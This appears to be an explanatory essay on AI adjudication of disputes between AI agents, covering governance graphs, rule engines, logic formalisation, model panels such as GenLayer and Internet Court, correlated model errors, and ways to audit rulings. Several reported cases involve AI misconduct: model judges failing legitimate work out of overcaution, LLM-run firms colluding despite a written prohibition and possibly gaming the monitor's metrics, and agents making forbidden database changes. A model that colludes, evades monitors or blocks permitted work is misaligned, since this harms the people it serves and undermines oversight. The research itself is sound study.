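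The market has two firms, each run by a language model, and two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can still collude by each leaving one product to the other firm, which gives each a near-monopoly.

The governance graph is a map of the positions a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and finally "suspended", with routes back for good behaviour. A public file called the manifest lists these positions and moves, the size of the fines, and the program that selects a move. The system issues the manifest before the firms make any decisions and does not change it during the run.

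A component called the Oracle checks each round's quantities and market shares and opens a case if they suggest collusion. It is a fixed calculation that does not call a language model. One of its four signals is market concentration, which it measures by squaring each firm's share of a product and adding the results. Two firms with half the market each give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a 90–10 split gives 0.82. To earn relief from penalties, the firms must bring concentration down to 0.65, so the larger firm can hold at most about 77 per cent.

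Once the Oracle has opened a case, the manifest's program requests a move, for example from "warning" to "fined". Another component, the Controller, can make only moves that the manifest lists. It checks that the requested move is listed, that the firm's current status allows it, and that any waiting period has passed. It then imposes the fine, which is 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit with a minimum of 200 dollars, and records the evidence and the move in a log that can be added to but not changed. Over the whole experiment, 12 suspensions went through, and the rules blocked another 244 requests because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for enough rounds in a row.

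Every step from the market data to the fine is therefore mechanical, but the Oracle does not measure exactly what the written norm prohibits. The norm sets a standard, which is that firms must choose their quantities independently. The programmers replaced that standard with a rule that only approximates it. The Oracle cannot observe how a firm made its choice, so it looks for signs such as synchronised changes and specialisation. But a firm may specialise innocently, because it can make one product more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds with the competitive outcome in mind and tried to avoid false alarms, but a firm that crossed a threshold while acting independently could still be fined.

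The experiment compared this institution with two alternatives, no governance and a written prohibition. The prohibition was a notice in each firm's prompt that banned collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

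| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings.

Some of that reduction may be superficial, because the grades and the fines were both based on measures of concentration and specialisation. Firms could have learnt to keep those measures low while coordinating in some other way. The governed firms also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

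The experiment tested the conduct of the governed agents, who correspond to the buyer and seller in a dispute. It did not test whether an adjudicator follows its rules, because the Oracle and the Controller were programs rather than language models. The failure of the written prohibition also does not show that a model acting as an adjudicator would ignore written rules. The firms' instructions to maximise profit gave them a reason to disregard the prohibition, while an adjudicator need not have a stake in the result.

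### A program that takes a model's scores

Disputes over the quality of work often need findings that can't be calculated from market shares. Seamus Brady's *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system in which a language model supplies the scores and a program draws the conclusion. The system runs an AI agent for weeks at a time and checks its actions before it takes them. A model scores the proposed action on features such as whether it reveals internal information. If the total is low, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a program compares the request with the agent's standing commitments.

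Each request and commitment has a rank, from "operational" at 100 to "ethical" at 6,000, and a strength, such as "required" or "ought". Six ordered rules resolve each conflict between a request and a commitment. The first applicable rule from a second set of eight then turns the results into a verdict. The verdict comes with a list of the rules applied in the comparisons.

In one of Brady's examples, somebody asks the agent to send a client a report that its operator has not reviewed. The program compares two aspects of the request with three commitments. In five of the six comparisons, the commitment wins because it ranks higher, and one of the winning commitments has legal rank. The second verdict rule prohibits an action when a proposition of legal rank or above wins in this way, so the agent refuses.

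In another example, the agent is asked to research European AI law for an internal briefing. All three commitments, including the legal one, again outrank the request, so under the same verdict rule the agent should refuse. Brady concludes that the research may proceed, because the rule applies only when a request overrides a commitment. But the request in the first example didn't override a commitment either. The two examples seem to apply the rule differently, and a reader can discover this because Brady sets out every step. It would have been much harder to find if the agent had only written a paragraph explaining its refusal.

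Brady also ran the conflict rules on all 7,056 possible pairs of propositions and found that the same pair always gave the same result. This tests only the program. If the model scores an action wrongly, Springdrift can reach a wrong verdict and still accurately list the rules that led to it.

### Translating prose into logic

Hiring a programmer to write the rules as a program makes no sense for a 40-dollar job. A language model could instead translate the prose terms into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, could then apply them. *FOL-Proof* (2026) points out that this moves the risk of faulty reasoning to the translation rather than removing it.

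Amazon Web Services sells a service of this kind, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A model turns a written policy into logical rules, which an expert can correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, several models each translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the service continues only if all the translations agree. The solver then classifies the answer as valid if the conclusion must be true under the rules, invalid if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if the rules allow either.

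In one example, a park charges 50 dollars for admission, with reductions for the low season and for pensioners. A pensioner asks whether 35.40 dollars is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The ordinary calculation gives a price of 35.75 dollars with tax, which supports the chatbot's answer. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the pensioner's discount, yet 15 dollars' worth of them lowers the total to about 35.34 dollars. The solver found this option and classified the answer as satisfiable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer and gave plausible reasoning.

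An and colleagues report that the service is more than 99 per cent sound. In a benchmark of 1,689 completed decisions, it approved 179 answers as valid, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. They measure soundness by counting the 10 errors against all 1,689 decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. For someone relying on an approval, the more useful error rate is 10 out of 179, or 5.6 per cent.

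| | Wrong approvals, as a share of approvals | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logic service, all three translations agreeing | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 7.3% | 55.0% |

The logic service's approvals were only slightly more reliable than those of a model judging directly, and it gave far fewer of them. It failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid answers. A company can accept this if its staff handle whatever the service does not approve, but an adjudicator with the same record would leave most well-founded claims for someone else to decide.

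The weak point is usually the translation of a rule into logic, rather than the solver. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, models tend to get the form of a logical statement right and its meaning wrong. The survey found no study where the error rate for meaning was below 10 per cent on open-ended tasks. If the formula is wrong, a solver can approve a plan that breaks the actual rule, giving false assurance.

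One safeguard is to translate each formal rule back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) withholds the original from the model doing the translation, so it has to work from the rule alone. Back-translation catches many mistakes, but *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) found that it missed rules that had lost a condition but stayed close to the original wording. In a contract dispute, the parties may be disagreeing about that missing condition.

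A rule sometimes has no single correct translation. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) translate "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" into four formulas that are not equivalent. The loosest accepts any valid credential, and stricter ones require particular security checks. One way to choose is to have a model translate a rule many times and take the most common result, but in 5 of 20 cases that experts reviewed, this gave a formula too weak to guarantee what the rule required.

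Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the formulas from strict to loose and move down one step at a time. At each step, they use a model only to check whether the extra cases the looser formula allows would still satisfy the sentence. None of the 20 results was too weak, but a check of 152 further statements found at least three that were.

For a security team, a formula that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too loose, but in a contract, a strict definition of "valid" protects the buyer at the seller's expense. The method can also work upwards from the loosest formula to find the minimum the sentence requires. A record that satisfies the strict formula is then valid, and one that fails the minimum is invalid. For records in between, which the formulas leave open, the parties could apply their term for disputes "not settled by the rules".

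The parties also need to agree on whether the prose or the program prevails if the two differ. If the prose prevails, a mistranslation is a departure from the rules, and the program will repeat it in every case. If the program prevails, its result is correct by definition, but a principal who read only the prose may have agreed to something else. Publishing both before the deal, along with a term stating which one prevails, at least lets the agents test the program for unexpected results.

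### Programmed checks and model judges

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a programmed check with model judges on the same cases. The cases came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. Im ran 2,160 conversations and recorded every change the agents made to the company's database. Two people then reviewed 120 of the conversations in detail. In 11 of them, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow the customer to cancel.

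The programmed check compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place. The model judges read the full conversation, with or without the policy.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
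| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The smaller model approved almost everything, with or without the policy. The stronger model, when given the policy, became so strict that it gave a failing grade to most of the conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A seller could meet every term and still expect to lose before such an adjudicator. These results come from one prompt design and a small sample, but they give reason not to assume that a capable model will apply a policy well just because it has the text.

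The check's perfect score on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because the check used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was due. In the cancellation case, the key had already settled the difficult question of whether the customer had a right to cancel. Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether a change should follow. That would not be enough for cancellations, which the policy allows for some customers and not for others. The company would have to program the conditions for allowing them.

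The check also doesn't test what the change was. The reviewers found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong. The check caught 24 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy. In most of the conversations the check missed, a change was due but its content or timing was wrong. In the dataset dispute, a check this simple would show that the seller had delivered a file but would not detect the duplicates.

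In another part of the study, a model reviewed each change before the agent could make it. It rejected one legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The confirmation was in the record, starting at character 950, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the reviewer. Better rules would not have helped, because the reviewer lacked the fact it needed to apply them.

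None of the automatic evaluators judged compliance with the whole policy any better than a rule that always answered "compliant". Even the two human reviewers agreed in only 65 per cent of cases at first, and in 74 per cent after clarifying the criterion. Im proposes turning each clause into a check on recorded events and marking the parts that need interpretation. *interwhen* (2026) does something similar for tau2-bench's retail policy. The rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the original payment source is easy to code, but an instruction to "respond as soon as possible" is harder to check. With the same approach, a program could determine whether the dataset arrived on time and count the duplicate records, leaving open only whether each business was still trading.

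## Panels of models and appeals to larger panels

Some disputes require judgement, such as whether a business is still trading or whether "unknown" counts as an answer in a telephone field. If a single model decides, the result may depend on random variation between runs or on a line its operator added to the prompt. A panel is meant to reduce both risks by having several models, run by different operators, decide the same case by majority vote. An operator who wanted to favour buyers would then need most of the panel to rule the same way.

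GenLayer is a blockchain project built around this idea. Its contracts can query language models and read web pages, which ordinary smart contracts cannot do. The network runs on computers called validators, each with its own operator and model.

### How GenLayer reaches a ruling

GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, a company article from May 2025, and the project's later documentation describe the procedure in much the same way.

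1. The network picks five validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader runs the contract, puts any questions to its model, and proposes a result.
3. The other four do the same work with their own models, compare their results with the leader's, and submit encrypted votes.
4. If a majority accepts the leader's result, it stands for the time being. If not, a new leader tries. If the validators still cannot agree, the case is "undetermined" and the contract does nothing, so in the dataset dispute the 40 dollars would stay in escrow until some other term released it.
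5. For a short period, anyone can deposit a bond and appeal. New validators decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader proposes a result and a larger panel votes on it. Further appeals double the panel again.

GenLayer's documents differ on who sits on the larger panel. The overview describes a "fresh, larger validator set", but in *Appeals Process* the original validators vote again alongside the new ones. Suppose each validator has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the first panel wrongly rules for the seller by three votes to two. An appeal adds six validators, for a total of eleven. If the first five repeat their votes, the buyer needs at least four of the six new votes and has a 90 per cent chance of getting them. Eleven fresh validators would get the case right 99 per cent of the time.

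GenLayer's article puts the cost of a panel at typically under a dollar and the time at under an hour. Even if the company's figures are right, a panel would suit a 40-dollar job better than a 30-cent purchase.

### When two answers count as the same

Two models rarely produce the same text, so whoever writes a contract must define which differences matter. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a contract that records the result of a sports match. The leader's model reads a web page and returns the winner, the score and an analysis. Each validator repeats the task and accepts the leader's answer if the winner and the score match its own. The contract then stores all three items, although no validator has checked the analysis.

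This works for a match, because the score is a fact anyone can look up. In the dataset dispute, suppose the contract compares only who gets the 40 dollars. One validator orders a refund because 300 records repeat a customer number. Another misreads the arrival time and thinks the file was late, and a third distrusts the seller. Together they make a majority, and the stored explanation is the one the leader wrote. The contract's author could guard against this by having the contract also compare the number of valid records and the term each validator relied on.

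Tolerances can hide disagreement too. In another of GenLayer's examples, models score a piece of work from 0 to 10, and scores one point apart count as agreement unless one of them is zero. If a contract paid the seller for any score of 7 or more, a validator that scored the work 6 would accept a leader's 7. Its vote would then count toward paying the seller, even though its own score would have meant a refund.

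The company article adds that, to save on fees, a developer can switch off the comparison and trust the leader's answer. The ruling then comes from one model, however many validators the network has. GenLayer's guide warns developers against a weaker form of the same mistake, in which validators check only that the leader's answer is in the right format. The parties therefore need to read the comparison code as well as the terms of the deal, because the code determines what the panel has to agree on.

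### Models and prompts chosen by operators

The parties can read the contract, but they do not choose the models that apply it. The network picks operators at random after the transaction arrives, and each operator chooses its own model. This design rules out naming a "model of record", which Rizner recommends. The choice of model matters most where the text leaves a gap, as it may have done in some of the Lemon disputes. Faced with the same gap, one random panel could decide for the buyer and another for the seller.

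Operators can also change some of the prompts. When a contract lets a model decide whether two answers are equivalent, the model uses a template that GenLayer supplies and operators can rewrite. GenLayer presents this as an advantage because operators can improve their validators' judgment without changing the contract, but it is a drawback for a party that wants fixed rules. If a contract required that "key facts must match", one operator's prompt could include the number of duplicates among the key facts and another's could leave it out. Validators would then apply different tests under the same contract, and neither party could have read the prompts before the deal. In the earlier notation, these prompts belong to *X*.

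A majority vote protects the parties when one operator uses an unusual prompt, but not when most operators make the same change. The simplest protection is to avoid the template and have a program compare named fields, as in the sports example. All validators then compare their answers the same way, but each operator still chooses the model that produces the answers.

### Internet Court

On 10 July 2026, 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard that connects existing systems for agents' identity, payments, escrow and disputes. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), disputes can go to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. The outlet discloses a business link to a company in the story, and everyone it quotes works for a participating organisation.

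Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a case would run. It is a set of instructions for agents using a test version from March. One agent creates an agreement that contains a statement, guidelines for the AI jury and limits on evidence, and the other agent accepts it. If the two later propose the same outcome, the contract pays out without a jury. Otherwise both submit evidence, and GenLayer's validators decide whether it supports the statement, contradicts it or is insufficient.

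Because the guidelines are part of the agreement, both sides can read the jury's instructions before they commit, which an ERC-8183 job does not guarantee. But one of the sample statements in the instructions is that a dataset "contains at least 10,000 labeled examples with >95% accuracy", which leaves open whether duplicates count. Evidence must be plain text, with no files or links, and the sample agreement limits each side to 10,000 characters, or one character per example. The jury could not open the file and count, so it would have to choose between the two sides' descriptions, and a larger jury would have the same two descriptions.

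The treatment of uncertain cases is also odd. The sample guidelines tell the jury to lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous, under which neither party prevails. Yet the contract then sends the escrowed money to the agent that created the agreement, so the side that wrote the statement gains if the evidence about it is unclear. The UNIDROIT default, by contrast, is to interpret unclear terms against the party that supplied them.

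Internet Court does not seem to have published a ruling in any dispute over real money. The test version used mock currency, and The Sociable's report of the launch mentions no decided case. Unchained's summary of a podcast with Albert Castellana, chief executive of GenLayer Labs, describes GenLayer as not yet live. It is therefore unknown how Internet Court's juries treat rules that conflict with the models' preferences.

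### Jurors who are paid to agree

Kleros has the longer record, and its jurors are people. *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum* calls it the most active platform of its kind. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, PNK, and gives them the evidence to review. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those who vote against it lose part of their stake.

Suppose a juror gains *r* for voting with the majority and loses *s* for voting against it. The juror thinks the majority will order a refund with probability *q*. The expected gains are

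*vote for a refund: q × r − (1 − q) × s*

*vote for the seller: (1 − q) × r − q × s*.

Voting for the refund is worth more whenever *q*, the chance that the others will order a refund, is above one half. Neither line depends on what the juror thinks the rules require. With a gain of 2 dollars, a loss of 1 dollar and a *q* of 40 per cent, voting for the refund is worth 20 cents on average and voting for the seller 80 cents. So even a juror who is certain that the terms require a refund does better by voting for the seller.

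The argument for this scheme is that jurors can use a clear text to predict what the others will do. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that people converge on without communicating. "By 12:00" is a good focal point because every juror expects the others to read it the same way. For a word like "valid", or a harsh term that most people would want to soften, the focal point may be the jurors' shared sense of fairness. Many jurors presumably also care about being right, which the formula leaves out.

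GenLayer's validators face a similar incentive. They earn rewards when their decisions match the majority, according to the crypto news site TokenPost, which expects this to encourage accurate decisions and better models. The rewards could also make the panel less varied, since the safest way to match other validators is to run the model most of them run.

### Condorcet's theorem in numbers

GenLayer bases its design on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, *n* jurors vote on it, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

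*P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, *P* rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, *P* falls towards 0.

| Panel size | Each member right 80% of the time | Each member right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
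| 11 | 99% | 25% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 16% |

The second column supports appeals, and the third counts against them. GenLayer's pitch deck, as quoted in *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, includes the condition that each participant must be "more likely than not" to be right. The overview in GenLayer's documentation omits this condition and describes a group of independent reasoners as more likely to be correct than an individual.

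A capable model will be right far more than 40 per cent of the time on average, but it can be much less accurate in some disputes. For example, models might be right 90 per cent of the time in four disputes out of five, but only 40 per cent of the time in the fifth, where the terms define a word in an unusual way that most models overlook. Each model is then right in 80 per cent of all disputes, a panel of five in 86 per cent, a panel of eleven in 85 per cent and a panel of 23 in 83 per cent. Enlarging the panel improves it slightly in the ordinary disputes, where it was already almost always right, and makes it steadily worse in the unusual ones. Losing parties who have read the terms closely would have most reason to appeal in the unusual disputes.

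### Models that make the same mistakes

The theorem also requires independent votes, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors matched, so if TokenPost is right that rewards push operators towards better models, the panel's errors may become more alike. Knowing which companies made two models did not reliably predict whether their errors would match. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

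Shared training data is a likely reason that models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It points out that all three learned from large parts of the same public internet, and suggests that similar training on human feedback and similar internal designs may also contribute. The correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the models seem to have seen the answers to a few questions during training.

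Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer counted as correct if it was the one most of 100 people had given. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated a correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if both fail on exactly the same items. The average, *φ*, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is then

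*k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*,

which for nine judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. If the nine judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right on about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Asking Kohli's judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. In Epstein's wargame panel, too, close agreement among the members was hardly any sign that a ruling was safe.

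At the same correlation of 0.391, five validators in GenLayer's appeals process would be worth 1.95 independent votes, and eleven would be worth 2.24. Unchained's summary mentions escalation to as many as 1,500 validators, which would be worth 2.55. No panel of any size could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56 votes.

Kohli's figures probably overstate the problem for clear contract terms. Some of the models are old, and many of the sentence pairs also divided human readers, so a model could be marked "wrong" only for disagreeing with a narrow majority of people. But ambiguity explains only part of the problem. On items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate task with fixed answers, the panel scored 92.7 per cent and its best member 95.5 per cent. A platform can't simply use the best member instead, because it needs cases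 with known answers to find out which model is best.

A vote also cannot produce an answer that no member gave. Chen (2026) therefore notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all members are wrong together in a share *β* of cases, no vote among them can be right in more than 1 − *β*. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 failed on 17 (5.2 per cent), whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and since the pool included the strongest public models of mid-2026, a few of these failures may come from errors in the answer key. Still, estimates based on how often two models err together seem to understate how often all of them do.

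### Agreement with each other and agreement with the text

A panel vote tends to cancel out errors that differ from one validator to the next, such as run-to-run noise or one operator's slanted prompt. It does not remove errors that the validators share, and it makes a ruling that contains them look more secure.

A panel of eleven models that all dislike duplicate records might vote unanimously for a refund when the terms exclude duplicates, and do the same when a tester reverses the term so that duplicates count as valid. The second ruling breaks the rule, but an appeal to 23 similar models would confirm both. A twelfth model on the original panel that applied the reversed term and voted to pay the seller would be outvoted, even though it was the only one to follow the rule. GenLayer's procedure has no step that would catch this error, because each validator compares the leader's result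 with its own, and both may come from the same preference. The procedure rewards appellants who are "correct", but it has no measure of correctness beyond the larger panel's decision.

When the terms leave a word undefined, agreement among judges may be more than a substitute for fidelity, because a shared practice can be part of what gives a rule its meaning, as it was for the baseball umpires and their strike zone. If nearly all data traders read "valid" as excluding duplicates, their agreement is good evidence of what the seller's agent should have expected. But the practice that counts is the one the parties relied on, and eleven models trained on much the same text may share a reading that no trader has. Where the terms define the word, the argument from shared practice fails, because the parties wrote the definition to replace the word's usual meaning.

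The reversed-rule test can also be run on a panel, using the majority's ruling in place of a single model's. Kohli and Chen scored their panels against fixed answer keys, so their results show how often models fail together, but not how often a majority follows a rule that its members would have rejected.

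## Checking that the published rules were the ones applied

A panel can outvote the one member that followed the rules, and a larger panel can then confirm the mistake. The fourth condition for being bound is therefore auditability, which means that an outsider can check how an adjudicator reached a ruling and notice such mistakes.

In the dataset dispute, the outsider hardly needs the adjudicator's help. Anyone with the repaired terms and the file can count the repeated customer numbers, find 9,700 valid records and conclude that the buyer should get 40 dollars back. If the adjudicator paid the seller, it departed from the rules, whatever its reasons. This is the best check there is, but it works only when the terms settle the case and the auditor can see the facts. It also passes an adjudicator that ignored the terms and happened to agree with them. An auditor who wants to know more has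 four things to find out:

1. which rules were in force when the agents made the deal
2. which model ruled, and under what instructions
3. what evidence reached the model
4. whether the rules decided the ruling

Cryptography can establish the text of the rules with very little effort, and the model and its input with more. An auditor needs experiments to check whether the rules determined the ruling, because cryptography cannot establish that.

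### The text in force

Either agent can later prove which terms they agreed to by using a hash, a short code computed from a document. The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows how to create two different documents with the same code.

The Legal Context Protocol makes it routine for agents to check that the published rules were the ones applied. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026, with Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors, according to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. The protocol's *Appendix A* follows one company's purchasing agent as it buys from the same online service at four levels of trust.

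At Level 1, the agent buys a single request to the service for at most 10 dollars. It reads the terms the seller has posted at a standard address, checks that they fall under the law of an acceptable country, and pays. The seller could change the terms the next day, and the agent would have only its own saved copy as evidence of the originals.

At Level 2, the agent enrols in a plan that may cost up to 5,000 dollars a month. The seller now publishes a hash with the terms, and the agent checks that it matches the document before accepting, so neither side can later substitute a different text. The sample hash in the appendix is a placeholder, the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!".

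At Level 3, the buyer commits to spending $25,000 a year. The buyer's policy lets the agent sign alone only below $10,000, so a person reads and approves the terms. The agent then signs the hash, along with the details of the deal and the time. At Level 4, the seller adds a returns process, legal contacts and a dispute clause with its own hash, and the agent checks that its principal accepts the arbitration rules named in that clause.

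The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* describes what remains open in law. No binding legal authority settles whether an agent's purchase at Level 1 commits its principal to the terms. The hash at Level 2 shows what the terms were, but the buyer's consent is still only implied. A signature at Level 3 makes the consent explicit, though a court may still have to decide whether the agent had authority to give it. Consumer law can override the terms at any level.

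The scope of the hash matters more for binding an adjudicator. The repaired dataset terms refer to an attached schema. If the hashed document contains only a link to the schema, someone could change which fields are compulsory without changing the hash. Someone could also change the instruction to the adjudicator, the question put to it or, on GenLayer, the code that compares the validators' answers, if the hash doesn't cover them. The example at Level 4 names the "AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules", but a seller could not learn from those rules what prompt an AI arbitrator receives. A platform could hash all these texts as one bundle. An auditor could then confirm what the parties agreed to, but would still need to know what the adjudicator received.

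### Logs and replays

The simplest record of what the adjudicator received is a signed log. For each case, the operator records the model's version, the full input and the output, and signs the entry with a private key. Each entry also contains a hash of the one before, so altering or removing an old entry leaves a hash that no longer matches. The governance graph's log, which accepts additions but no changes, serves the same purpose.

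A log of this kind proves that the operator has not changed the entries since recording them, but they may have been false from the start. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it is meant to expose. An operator that ran a cheap model can sign an entry naming an expensive one, or omit the line about preferring buyers from the prompt it records.

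Honest record-keepers also miss relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for occasions when its models had reached the open internet during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. A seller who lost a dispute would be relying on someone else's records, whereas Anthropic was searching its own.

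One defence is to make the operator commit to all its records before anyone chooses which to inspect. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this order for checking how AI developers use their computers, and suggests randomly sampling the committed records to reduce the amount of checking. If a dispute platform's escrow runs on a public ledger, the auditor can also check the number of logged rulings against the number of payouts that followed disputes.

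The auditor can then replay a sampled case by running the logged model on the logged input and comparing the result with the logged one. Small rounding differences can change a model's output, so an exact match requires software that always does the arithmetic in the same order. It also requires random choices to start from a recorded seed. The auditor also needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Song points out that customers of a closed model don't have its weights, the seed or any hidden prompt. Replay therefore suits open models, or closed models whose operator trusts the auditor with a copy.

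Some replay methods compare the model's internal numbers at intermediate steps instead of its final text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies a weakness in these methods. An operator could write a ruling by hand, run the model over the finished text and record the resulting numbers. The replay would succeed even though the model never generated the ruling. To catch this, the auditor has to check that the model's own sampling would have produced the text.

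A party can check much less without the operator's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the field, found only one check of this kind that a customer can run alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a known copy of the model, then tests statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4 per cent. If the model is closed, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That could reveal a change such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the Lemon experiment, but not which model decided a particular case.

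### Secure hardware

A processor with a secure area can hash the software it loads and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation. An auditor who has inspected the software can compare its hash with the signed one to learn whether that software, and no other, was running. If the software also hashes the weights and the prompt, the attestation covers them too.

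The parties then trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. According to Song, this means trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. The method also ties a platform to particular chips. Somebody must still decide which software is acceptable. In Anthropic's design for confidential computing, this is decided by a keyserver, which releases decryption keys to approved software. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers. A seller would have good reason to want this, because a platform that approves its own software could approve a version with a biased prompt.

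### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a ruling without relying on a trusted chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash. For each ruling, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights computed this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two cases in which this would help: a routing service that secretly substitutes a different model to cut costs, and an attacker who alters the output on its way to the user. Either could change who wins a dispute.

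Proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token output from a model with 13 billion parameters (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). That estimate counted the full proving time for each token separately. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's processing of a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. FlashProve, from Anthropic and collaborators, handles a much larger model. The FlashProve figures below come mainly from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

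| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks the random choice of words | No | Yes |

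The two overheads are measured from different baselines, so they can't be used to judge which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a 40-dollar dataset but about a fifth of the price of a 30-cent purchase. The length limit would become a problem before cost did. Ten thousand records at ten tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, while Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens. This is another reason to let a program count the duplicates.

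An exact proof requires a slight change to the model. Ordinary models compute with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and the workload. Sable therefore proves a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's top choice for the next token matches the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. On general knowledge and arithmetic tests, whole-number versions of two related models scored within two points of the originals. But a close dispute could be decided differently, so a platform would have to test, publish and run the whole-number version itself.

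FlashProve also has gaps. According to Solberg, each proof checks a single token by default, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. A ruling could therefore lose its final sentence without the proof revealing it. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

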